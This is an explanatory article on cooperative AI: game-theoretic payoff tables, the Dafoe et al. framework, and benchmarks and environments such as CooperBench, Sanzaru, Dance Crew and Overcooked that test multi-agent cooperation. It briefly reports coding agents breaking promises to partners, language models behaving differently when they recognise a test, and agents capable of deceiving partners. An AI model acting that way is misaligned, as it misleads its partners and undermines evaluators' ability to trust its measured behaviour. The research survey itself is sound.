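# Understanding, communication and commitment as cooperative capabilities of AI agents, and environments that test them

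## Understanding, communication and commitment, and the small games that separate them

Cooperative capabilities let an agent work with others to reach outcomes that they all prefer and that none of them could bring about alone. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a person, a government, or the software that steers a self-driving car. Understanding is taking adequate account of the consequences of one's actions and of other agents' behavior, beliefs and desires. Communication is passing information or intentions to another agent through signals it can interpret. Commitment is binding oneself to a course of action so that others can rely on it, even when one would benefit from abandoning it.

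Two drivers who reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends may need understanding, communication or commitment. One may see from the other car's braking that its driver means to wait. If the braking is ambiguous, a flash of the headlights can settle who goes first. If both want to go first, the driver who is already on the bridge and cannot easily reverse will cross first.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed dividing cooperative capabilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Institutions here are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape how a group interacts. Its eight authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They wanted to found a field, Cooperative AI, that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint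 welfare. They also called for training tasks in which cooperative capabilities are crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable and measurable. The paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to a summary of it by GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe then worked.

### Why pure conflict was the wrong place to look

Situations with several agents differ in how much the agents' interests agree. Under pure common interest, whatever is better for one agent is better for all, while under pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most situations have mixed motives, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. For example, a buyer and a seller may both want a deal but disagree about the price.

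Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI research had focused too much on pure conflict. Its most famous multi-agent results came from backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft, where a player gains nothing by helping the opponent. Researchers had a technical reason to prefer such games. In a two-player game of pure conflict, the strategy that best protects a player against the worst case is also the game-theoretic solution, and a standard algorithm can find it efficiently. These guarantees no longer hold when the players' interests overlap.

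Yet pure conflict is rare among possible games. If two players have two options each, and each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to join forces, if only against the third. To see what researchers studied, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that keywords are a rough guide. The counts support the claim that machine learning neglected common-interest games relative to the other fields, but 15% is too small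 a share to show that it studied little besides pure conflict.

### How to read a payoff table

The paper uses four games to separate the capabilities, each small enough to work through by hand. Two players, Row and Column, each choose between two options at the same time. A table lists the payoffs for each combination of choices, with Row's first.

A best response is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. An option is dominant if it is the best response to everything the other might do. A player who is unsure what the other will do can compare options by their expected payoffs, which are the sums of each option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

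### Understanding, and the assurance game

Dafoe and colleagues define understanding broadly enough to include strategies that evolution or training has fitted to the behavior of others, even without deliberate reasoning. Their example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It works as if it were based on predictions that the other player will return cooperation and that retaliation will deter defection. A game theorist can adopt tit-for-tat because of these predictions, but selection can also produce it without any reasoning.

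An agent first needs to understand the world, meaning the consequences of its own actions. Other agents' actions can help with this, because they can reveal what those agents privately know. The agent also needs to predict what others will do, including how they will respond to its actions. Since nobody can observe another agent's whole strategy, it often helps to know the causes of behaviour, above all preferences, which people may be unable to state fully or may have reason to misstate. Finally, an agent may need to understand beliefs about beliefs. Row may need to know what Column expects Row to do, which depends on what Column thinks Row expects, and so on. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour.

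In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, and would like Row to choose it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on the same one.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row plays D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Suppose Row sees only its own payoffs and thinks Column will play C with probability *p*. Row's expected payoff is *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) from C and 1 − *p* from D, so C is better only when *p* is above about 0.524. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to play C or D, it expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it plays D. Column plays C, which gives Row 0 and Column 0.5. Both would have got 1 if Row had played C.

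Row can resolve this doubt by looking at Column's payoffs. Column gets 1 or 0.5 from C and 0 from D, so C is dominant. A Row that knows this, and trusts Column to act on it, sets *p* near 1 and plays C without any messages between them. A Row that always played C for no reason would do equally well, and a single play of the game would not be enough to tell the two apart.

More understanding can sometimes undermine cooperation. Suppose two players know exactly how many rounds they will play of a game that tempts each to cheat. In the last round, cheating cannot affect later play, so both cheat. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning requires each player to know that the other knows the length of the game, and so on through as many layers as there are rounds. Players whose mutual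 knowledge has fewer layers cannot carry the reasoning back to the first round, so their cooperation can survive.

### Communication, and the Stag Hunt

Communication requires common ground, the background knowledge that sender and receiver share. Dafoe and colleagues compare the hand signs of scuba divers, a small fixed vocabulary that leaves little room for error, with American Sign Language, which takes far longer to learn but can express almost anything. Channels also differ in bandwidth (the amount of information they carry in a given time) and in delay. A radio signal takes between three and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so engineers cannot steer a rover there in real time. They send it general instructions, and it must find its own way. Communication also includes teaching, which is hard for a machine to learn because a teacher finds out how well a lesson worked only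 after the pupil has learned from it. Deception becomes a problem when the interests of sender and receiver diverge.

The Stag Hunt shows what communication adds. A stag feeds two hunters well, but catching it takes both. Either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Row hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Row should hunt stag only if *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) is above 0, where *p* is the probability that Column hunts stag. This requires *p* to be above about 0.545. Studying Column's payoffs does not help Row here, because they mirror its own and Column faces the same uncertainty. If Row can say "stag" and Column believes it, Column's best response is stag, and Row then does best by hunting stag too.

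Saying the word doesn't itself change the payoffs or bind anybody, so it is cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a listener should believe such a message. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "Stag" passes the first test, but whether it passes the second depends on the payoffs. The economist Robert Aumann pointed to a version in which hunters who catch a stag together get 9 each, while a hunter who goes after small game gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both do. A hunter who has no intention of hunting stag still gains by persuading the other to hunt it, so Aumann concluded that the announcement conveys no information. In the 2020 table, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by lying.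 The 2020 paper's claim that one word solves the problem depends partly on those payoffs.

People are less suspicious of messages than Aumann's argument implies they should be. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, had students in Barcelona play Aumann's kind of game for ten rounds, with a new random pairing each time. Without messages, players chose the risky option, which corresponds to stag, 35% of the time. When one player in each pair could first tick a box announcing a choice, the share rose to 91%. Charness then had the sender choose an action before writing the message, and both players knew this. There is no obvious theoretical reason for the order to matter, but the share fell to 47%, and outcomes no longer differed detectably from those of players who could not communicate.

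When two parties' interests only partly align, talk can still convey some of the truth. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who would like an employer to think her slightly more able than she is. Exact claims about her ability do not work, because she inflates them by whatever amount the employer discounts them. But she has reason to be honest about which broad category she falls into, because claiming the next one up may get her a job that she cannot handle. The more she wants to exaggerate, the broader the categories must be, until her claims convey nothing.

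### Commitment, in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Row drives straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives straight, and the drivers prefer different ones. In a third, each chooses at random. If Column swerves with probability *p*, Row's expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5*p* from swerving and 1.5*p* from driving straight. These payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.5. When both drivers swerve with this probability, they crash a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75.

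Talk alone does not solve the drivers' problem. "I will drive straight" is self-committing, since if the other driver believes it and swerves, the speaker does best by driving straight. But a driver who secretly plans to swerve also wants to be believed, because that brings a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. The listener therefore has reason to doubt the announcement, and can make the same one in return. If Row instead locks its steering wheel where Column can see it, Column gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so it swerves. This prevents the crash and raises the total payoff from 1.5 to 2.

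Row gets more than all of that gain, while Column ends with 0.5, less than the 0.75 it could expect from two coin tosses. This kind of one-sided commitment is as much a threat as a promise, and if both drivers lock their wheels at once, they will crash.

A conditional commitment is a commitment to act in a certain way only if the other party does its part. Such commitments are useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive situations in which each agent gains by defecting but all lose if all defect.

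| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 1.5*p* − 0.5 and defecting is worth 1.5*p*. Defecting is worth 0.5 more whatever *p* is, so Row should defect regardless of what it believes about Column. Understanding Column better therefore can't help, and both end with 0. A promise to cooperate fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Charness also ran this game, as a check on the Stag Hunt results. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative.

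If Row commits unconditionally to cooperating, Column defects and gets 1.5, leaving Row with −0.5, which is worse than the 0 Row gets when both defect. If Row can instead commit to cooperating if and only if Column does, Column gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so both cooperate and get 1 each. Because the players move simultaneously, Row cannot wait to see what Column does, so this commitment requires some mechanism that ties Row's action to Column's.

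All these calculations assume players who pursue their payoffs consistently, and not every language model does. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play repeated versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony, a game with nothing to negotiate because cooperating is always the best response. Yet when two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B played Harmony without messages, both changed their action every round in 591 of 600 pairings. When each agent could send one non-binding sentence before every round, agents' rate of switching actions in Harmony fell by 43.5 percentage points, averaged over the four models tested. Over all four games it fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and cooperative choices became more common. Since Harmony poses no strategic problem, the messages must have steadied behaviour there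 in some other way than by resolving one. A rise in cooperation after researchers open a message channel therefore does not by itself show that the agents are telling each other anything useful. The models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the size of the effect varied widely among them.

### What makes a commitment hold

A commitment device is anything that makes a commitment hold. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft devices, which change an action's payoff, from hard devices, which remove the action. A penalty for breach is a soft device, while an invading general who burns the boats so that the army can't retreat is using a hard one. One party can set up some devices alone, but others need everyone's consent.

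One-sided, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because an agent can often just do something that is hard to undo. For example, a large firm that adopts a technical standard gives everybody else a reason to follow. One-sided conditional commitments are rarer, since the agent must bind itself to a whole pattern of responses. Agents usually make conditional commitments binding through contracts, which all parties must sign. But several one-sided conditional commitments can together have the same effect as a contract. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states each pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

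Repetition and reputation can sustain cooperation without a contract. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma above has the same chance of continuing after each round, and Column plays tit-for-tat. Row gains 0.5 by defecting now. If it then returns to cooperation, it gets −0.5 instead of 1 in the next round, a loss of 1.5. Row can therefore expect no net gain from defecting once the chance of a next round reaches one in three. Reputation extends the same logic to strangers, because an agent that defects against one partner risks its good name with others. This works better for people and firms than for software. As *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out, anyone can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to lose.

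Two other kinds of device do not depend on a lasting identity. Agents can hand the decision to a trusted third party, or they can rely on technology, such as a contract written as a program that executes itself, or tamper-proof sensor recordings that let others check afterwards what a vehicle did.

### Why institutions belong to the group

Most of these devices depend on institutions, which belong to a group rather than to any single agent. A contract needs a court or a substitute for one, and a reputation needs people who pass on what they have heard. The simplest institutions are conventions, such as driving on the right, which hold because nobody gains by departing from them alone. Norms add praise and blame, and formal institutions assign roles, powers and penalties. An agent can learn a convention, but the convention exists only if others share it, unlike a good model of a partner or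 a talent for clear messages, which an agent can have by itself.

Dafoe and colleagues explain the difference using two perspectives. The individual perspective is concerned with how one agent can do well among others, which usually leads to understanding, communication and commitment. A planner instead considers how a whole population can do well, and changes the rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a planner might fine defectors. With these payoffs, any fine above 0.5 makes cooperation dominant, even for players with no special skill in any of the three capabilities. The paper cites a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that changing the game in this way is the harder and more important problem. It also makes agents harder to test, since good results may come from the rules rather than from the agents' capabilities.

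### Where the three run together

The three capabilities can be cleanly separated only in games this small. Row's locked steering wheel is useless unless Column sees it, so commitment depends on communication. Communication depends on understanding, because the sender has to guess what the listener already knows and how they will interpret the message. One capability can also substitute for another. If Row can predict what Column will do, Row does not have to ask.

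An older account, published by the philosopher Michael Bratman in 1992, divides cooperation differently. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists his three features of a cooperative activity, such as two people painting a house together: the partners respond to each other's intentions and actions, they are committed to the joint activity, and they are committed to supporting each other in it. They must also intend their detailed plans to fit together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, if one partner plans to paint the house green all over and the other purple, they do not yet share an intention to paint it.

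Commitment in Bratman's sense differs from commitment in Chicken, because his partners hold to a settled intention and no device compels them. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, adds that each partner's intention normally lasts only as long as the other's does. That resembles a conditional commitment, but he argues that it needs no promise or obligation. The members of a string quartet can keep together because each intends that they play the piece and adjusts to the others. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert disagrees, and holds that nobody may withdraw from a joint activity without the others' agreement. Bratman's account starts from people who already want to act together. The 2020 framework has to cover those who do not, so it needs commitments that hold even when someone is tempted to break them.

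Four of the eight researchers who wrote the 2020 paper, and two others, argued in a 2021 *Nature* commentary that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) offers some support for that view. The researchers gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks that required each agent to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked in separate copies and could message each other at any time, and the researchers then merged the results and tested them. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Part of that gap comes from dividing the information, since the single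 agent could read both assignments. But the pairs could share what they knew, and messaging did not raise their success rate, though it reduced the number of conflicting edits.

Khatua and colleagues trace the failures to three sources that nearly match the 2020 list: agents sent vague, late or wrong messages, departed from what they had promised, and held false expectations about what their partners were planning or could see. The second source differs from the commitment problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conflicting edits made both agents fail, so an agent that promised to leave a piece of code alone and then rewrote it had nothing to gain, and a penalty clause would have had no temptation to remove. Such an agent lacked follow-through, or perhaps an understanding that its partner was relying on its word.

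## What makes a task a test of one capability

Researchers usually test cooperative agents in training environments, which are simulated tasks that an agent can attempt many times. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is whatever it can see of the situation, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that training tries to increase. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a match or a fixed number of time steps. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions.

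The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. Many designers give later rewards less weight, so that a reward *r* after *t* steps counts as γ<sup>*t*</sup>*r*, where γ is between 0 and 1. When several agents share an environment, each agent's return also depends on the others' policies, so a solution is an equilibrium among policies.

The designer also has to decide who receives which rewards. Each agent can receive its own reward, or every agent can receive the total. Sharing the total gives the agents a pure common interest, even in a game that would otherwise set them against each other.

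### Four criteria and one comparison

Dafoe and colleagues set four criteria for such environments without defining them, but each has a natural reading. A capability is crucial to success if agents that lack it cannot do well. It is non-trivial if using it takes some skill, which rules out a game whose designer has already tied each message to the right response. It is learnable if agents can acquire it from the rewards in a practical amount of training, and measurable if the score or some other record of play shows whether they have it.

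An experimenter can determine whether a capability is crucial to a task by subtracting the best score agents can reach without it from the best score they can reach with it. The experimenter can remove communication by closing the message channel, and commitment by taking away the commitment device. Hiding a partner's past actions or payoffs removes most of the information an agent could use to understand that partner.

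The one-sided assurance game fails this test as it stands, because a Row that always plays C scores 1, just like a Row that sees Column's payoffs. Having a coin toss decide in each episode whether Column prefers C or D fixes this. A Row that sees Column's payoffs still scores 1 every time, while a Row that cannot see them averages 0.45 by always playing C and 0.5 by always playing D. Understanding Column therefore raises the best average score Row can get by half a point per episode.

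For commitment, the "best score" has to be one that self-interested agents can sustain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 1 each with or without a contract, so removing the contract doesn't change the highest score in the table. But it lowers the best equilibrium from 1 each to 0 each.

### Why a shared reward or a high score is not enough

In larger environments nobody can work out these numbers by hand, and researchers have often called a task cooperative simply because the agents share a reward. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) explain in *Certifying cooperation* why a shared reward is not enough. One example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of battles between a team of learning agents and the game's built-in AI. In many of these battles, a policy given only the elapsed time, with no information about allies or enemies, still wins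 a fair share of the time. Hiding the partners therefore reduces performance less than one would expect in a task meant to require teamwork.

Molinghen and colleagues made the comparison exactly in a simpler environment. Coloured agents on a grid must collect gems and reach exits. Laser beams kill any agent of a different colour, but an agent of the beam's own colour can block it while the others pass. The researchers translated each layout into a logical formula and used a solver to search for a way to win within a fixed number of steps without any agent blocking a beam for another. If a layout has a solution but the solver finds none without blocking, every way to win requires one agent to help another.

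They then trained five learning algorithms and tested them on new layouts. Where teams could win without help, the average share of agents that reached an exit rose from 31% after training on one layout to 81% after training on 500, and whole teams succeeded up to 79% of the time. Where help was necessary, at most 29% of agents reached an exit and whole teams succeeded at most 0.4% of the time.

So a task can satisfy one criterion and fail another. Agents needed help on these layouts, but the algorithms barely learned to give it, probably in part because shielding a teammate earns no reward of its own. The choice of measure also mattered, because the number of agents that reached an exit suggested moderate success even though almost no team cooperated well enough to finish. The solver proves that one agent must shield another, but the helper might do so by following a memorised route, without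 understanding its teammate.

### Estimating the difference by experiment

Most environments are too complicated for a proof, so researchers estimate the two scores by running agents under both conditions. An ablation is an experiment that removes one element to see how much the result depended on it.

*CoCoBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for teams of two to four agents, measures performance with and without messages. Averaged over four models, agents that planned separately completed 36.7% of the tasks without messages and 39.6% with them. A single planner that saw everything the agents saw and chose all their actions completed 48.0%. Messages therefore recovered about a quarter of what the agents lost by planning separately. The single planner had nobody to communicate with and still failed more than half of the tasks, so most of the failures in the other two conditions probably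 had little to do with communication.

Ablations can mislead in two ways. If agents learn with a message channel and the experimenter closes it only for the test, their score may collapse, even though a team trained without the channel would have done just as well by other means. Training a second team without the channel avoids this problem. An open channel can also raise scores without carrying useful information, as the Harmony results of Lorè and colleagues suggest. To check for this, the experimenter can replace the real messages with messages from an unrelated episode. If the score stays up, the agents were not relying on the content of the messages.

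A difference of zero is also ambiguous, since the agents may not need the capability or may be too poor at it to benefit. A single-agent version of the task helps to tell which. Khatua and colleagues found that messages did not help pairs of coding agents, but a solo agent succeeded more often than the pairs, which suggests that the pairs had plenty to gain from sharing what they knew.

The single-agent version also measures general skill, which any cooperative task needs to some degree. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) presents 120 bomb-defusal puzzles for teams of three language-model agents, one of which cannot hear, one cannot speak and one cannot see. The puzzles fall into seven families, each targeting a different coordination ability. Seven models solved 49% of the puzzles on average, ranging from 20% to 86%. From the records of the 771 failures, Li and colleagues attributed about 60%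 to communication, so about 40% had another cause even though the puzzles were designed around blocked channels. Some agents also tried to use channels that their teammates did not have, although their instructions described the roles. This looks more like a failure to understand the teammate than to phrase a message well.

The remaining control is to change the partners. Agents that train together can settle on habits that work only with each other, and neither an ablation nor a single-agent version will reveal this. Molinghen and colleagues cite the cooking game Overcooked, where agents scored well with copies of themselves and worse with a model of a human player. An agent's success with a partner it has never met is better evidence that it can adapt to others.

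### A worked example: Dance Crew

In *Environment Design for Cooperative AI* (2023), Jake Amo, a master's student at the University of Edinburgh, set out to build environments around particular cooperative capabilities. Amo points out that more than 60% of the cooperative reinforcement learning papers in a survey of work published in 2021 used only one of two environments. The dissertation is a student project from before language-model agents became common test subjects, but the simplest of its three games is small enough to check by hand.

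In Dance Crew, five agents on a grid try to please a crowd. At each time step, each agent either moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put and performs a "flashy" solo. The crowd likes unison, but likes a single soloist even more.

| What the five dancers do | Rewards | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| All perform a solo | −2 each | −10 |
| They move in different directions | −1 each | −5 |
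| All move in the same direction | 1 each | 5 |
| One performs a solo and four move in the same direction | 5 for the soloist, 2 for each of the others | 13 |

If two or more dancers perform a solo at once, each of them gets −2 and everyone else gets −1. A dancer that takes the same action three times in a row gets −1 until it does something else, so no dancer can keep the solo without a penalty. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the highest possible total is 1,300.

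Each dancer observes 19 numbers. Three give its own position and last action, and twelve give the relative positions and last actions of the other four dancers. The last four are the dancer's distances to the edges of the grid.

Amo wanted the dancers to learn what he calls sympathy for each other's limitations, which falls under understanding in the 2020 framework. Suppose two dancers stand against the left wall and a third moves left. Neither of the two can follow, and only one of them can perform the solo, so the other will spoil the formation. The team can then score at most −5 on that step instead of 13. The third dancer can avoid this by noticing where its teammates are and choosing another direction. A dancer that thinks further ahead will also avoid leading the group into such a position.

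Amo ran eight standard learning algorithms five times each. Five of the algorithms reached 1,300 in at least one run. The three that fell short all use information about the whole team during training. COMA learned to move in unison but did not learn to use solos, without which a team can score at most 500. MAA2C and MAPPO settled into a repeating pattern of two steps worth 13 and then one worth 5, for a total of about 1,030. A crew would show this pattern if one dancer took every solo and no other dancer took over when it had to pause. Amo used the algorithms' default settings and warns that better settings might have changed the ranking.

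Amo saw that most trained crews learned to keep each other away from the edges, and took this as a sign that they understood their teammates' limits. But a crew can reach 1,300 without observing anything except the time. Dancer A performs a solo for two steps while the others move up and then down. Dancer B then does the same while A joins the others. Everyone is now back where they started, nobody has taken the same action three times in a row, and every step has earned 13. The crew can repeat this until the episode ends, as long as nobody starts in the top row or directly below A or B.

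From such starting positions, the dancers do just as well when they can't see each other, so the game does not test understanding of teammates. An experimenter could fix this by starting the dancers in random cells, often against a wall, so that no fixed routine always works. Another fix, which Amo suggests as future work, is to replace one dancer with a stranger that has learned a different routine.

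### Does Dance Crew test trust and commitment?

Amo also writes that the game involves trust and commitment, because each dancer has to rely on the others to keep to the routine. Whether it does depends on who gets the rewards. The training software he used required a single reward for the whole team, so every dancer received the team total. A dancer that performs a second solo therefore lowers its own reward from 13 to −7, along with everyone else's. No dancer gains by departing from the routine. Preventing departures would not raise the best score the crew can sustain, so this version tests coordination, as the Stag Hunt does.

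If each dancer received its own reward, the dancers would want different things. Suppose two of them, Row and Column, both want the solo, and the other three move in the same direction as any dancer who is not performing a solo.

| | Column moves | Column performs a solo |
|---|---|---|
| Row moves | 1, 1 | 2, 5 |
| Row performs a solo | 5, 2 | −2, −2 |

The game has the same three kinds of equilibrium as Chicken. In the one where both dancers choose at random, each performs a solo half the time, so they clash on a quarter of the steps. Each expects 1.5, less than the 2 that either would get by giving way.

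A commitment would therefore help both dancers. If Row visibly commits to the solo, Column does best by moving and gets 2 instead of 1.5. In Chicken, the driver who gives way to a commitment ends up worse off than before. In this respect the dancers' game is closer to an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching curriculum, *Cooperative Agents*, in which two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each would rather hear the other's choice than go alone.

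The dancers could also take turns, which would give each an average reward of 3.5. Once they have agreed on an order, neither gains by departing from it, since a solo out of turn earns a reward of −2 instead of 2. With individual rewards, the game would therefore test whether agents can agree on who leads, and a commitment device could help them do so. But a player still couldn't gain by breaking the agreement, as it can in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Amo left the version with individual rewards to future research.

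His other two environments are tower-defence games, in which agents stop ghosts from reaching the end of a path, either by zapping them or by placing towers that do so. In the tower-placing game, one agent regularly placed two or three fewer towers than its teammates and collected the same shared reward. Amo calls this free riding, but the agent had more likely failed to learn than chosen to shirk. Placing a tower doesn't reduce an agent's reward, every missing tower lowered that agent's own reward too, and none of the algorithms learned to play this game well.

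### The objection to testing with games

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues against relying on such games. Results from simple games are easy to interpret but may not carry over to more complicated situations. A complex game may be more realistic, but success in it also depends on general reasoning, which is hard to separate from cooperativeness. Language models can also behave differently when the story around a game changes, even if the payoffs stay the same. Their training data probably includes discussions of the famous games, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

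Tilli adds that weak agents may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their own goals, which would falsely reassure researchers. This was a bigger problem in 2025 than it is now. Tewolde writes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Tewolde also cites research in which models built for stronger reasoning cooperated less.

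Tilli instead proposes studying the properties of agents one at a time. Some experiments would measure how strongly an agent has a property, such as the ability to predict a partner's responses or a tendency to keep promises even when doing so is to its disadvantage. Others would measure how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. One existing result of this kind is that language models manage a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. Researchers can test a single property in many different tasks, so that the result doesn't depend on one story or puzzle.

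Tilli acknowledges that the proposal may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties, and that researchers may leave out an important one. A later workshop version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), adds properties that appear only when an agent interacts with others. Researchers still need some kind of multi-agent task to study those.

The objection is strongest when a game score is read as a forecast, and weaker when researchers use games to compare conditions. Tewolde and colleagues kept the games and the language models the same and changed only the mechanism for supporting cooperation. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.072 without any mechanism and 0.801 when they could make contracts. Familiarity with the games cannot easily explain that gap, because the models played the same games in both conditions.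 Framing could still affect the size of the gap, so the comparison needs repeating with different stories. Likewise, a single-agent version of a complex task can show how much of the task is general reasoning. Neither control establishes that contracts would work as well in a real market, and Tewolde and colleagues describe their results as a starting point for tests in richer environments.

Tilli also accepts that simulations can check whether agents with certain properties interact as researchers predicted. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a call for research proposals that the Cooperative AI Foundation issued with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, takes a similar position. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes "toy systems" such as repeated matrix games only if applicants have no credible way to extend their results to realistic groups of agents.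 In its own text for the call, Schmidt Sciences says stylised games have led to important progress, but it asks for testbeds where agents have tools, memory and budgets and interact over long periods.

### Capability and disposition

Some of the properties Tilli lists are things an agent can do, and others are things it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes these as capabilities and propensities (also called dispositions). For example, an agent may be able to deceive its partners but rarely do so.

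A score measures an agent's capability only if the agent is trying to score high. Training shaped Amo's dancers entirely by reward, so they had no other aim. A language model comes to a game with habits from earlier training, so a low score may mean that it cannot cooperate or that it is not inclined to. An experimenter can distinguish these by running the game twice, first telling the model to earn as much as it can and then giving it the rules without saying what to aim for. A model that does well only in the first run has the capability but is not inclined to use it.

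An agent can also be disposed to cooperate without having the capabilities that make cooperation safe. For example, the Foundation doubts that many people would deploy an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because others could exploit it. An agent that could make conditional commitments would do just as well with cooperative partners, without that risk.

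## Predicting a partner from its actions in Overcooked and Hanabi

When all players share one reward, an agent trying to score high has no reason to mislead its partner or break a promise, but it can still fail by misjudging what the partner will do. Researchers have studied agents' understanding of their partners mainly with the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. In Overcooked both players see the whole kitchen, while in Hanabi each player sees every hand except their own.

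### Two cooks in a narrow kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and they have 400 steps to deliver as many soups as they can.

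The five kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily block each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. Coordination Ring is a loop where cooks walking in opposite directions collide. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

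The usual way to train agents for such games is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. It had already produced agents that could beat experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argue that it worked because those games are competitive. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the real one's mistakes, but an agent that relies on a perfect partner does worse when the partner makes a mistake. In their example, an agent chooses the path that would earn 8 points with an ideal partner, but gets 1 point, the worst possible result, when the partner takes a wrong turn.

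To test this, the researchers recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained two networks to imitate them, each on half of the recordings. One imitator was the practice partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match even an agent trained only to imitate people. The agent that had practised with an imitator did much better with the stand-in.

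Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitator beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but only after the researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people obstructed the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

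The self-play agents had rigid habits. In Coordination Ring they usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. The agent that had practised with the imitator used both pots and could lead or follow.

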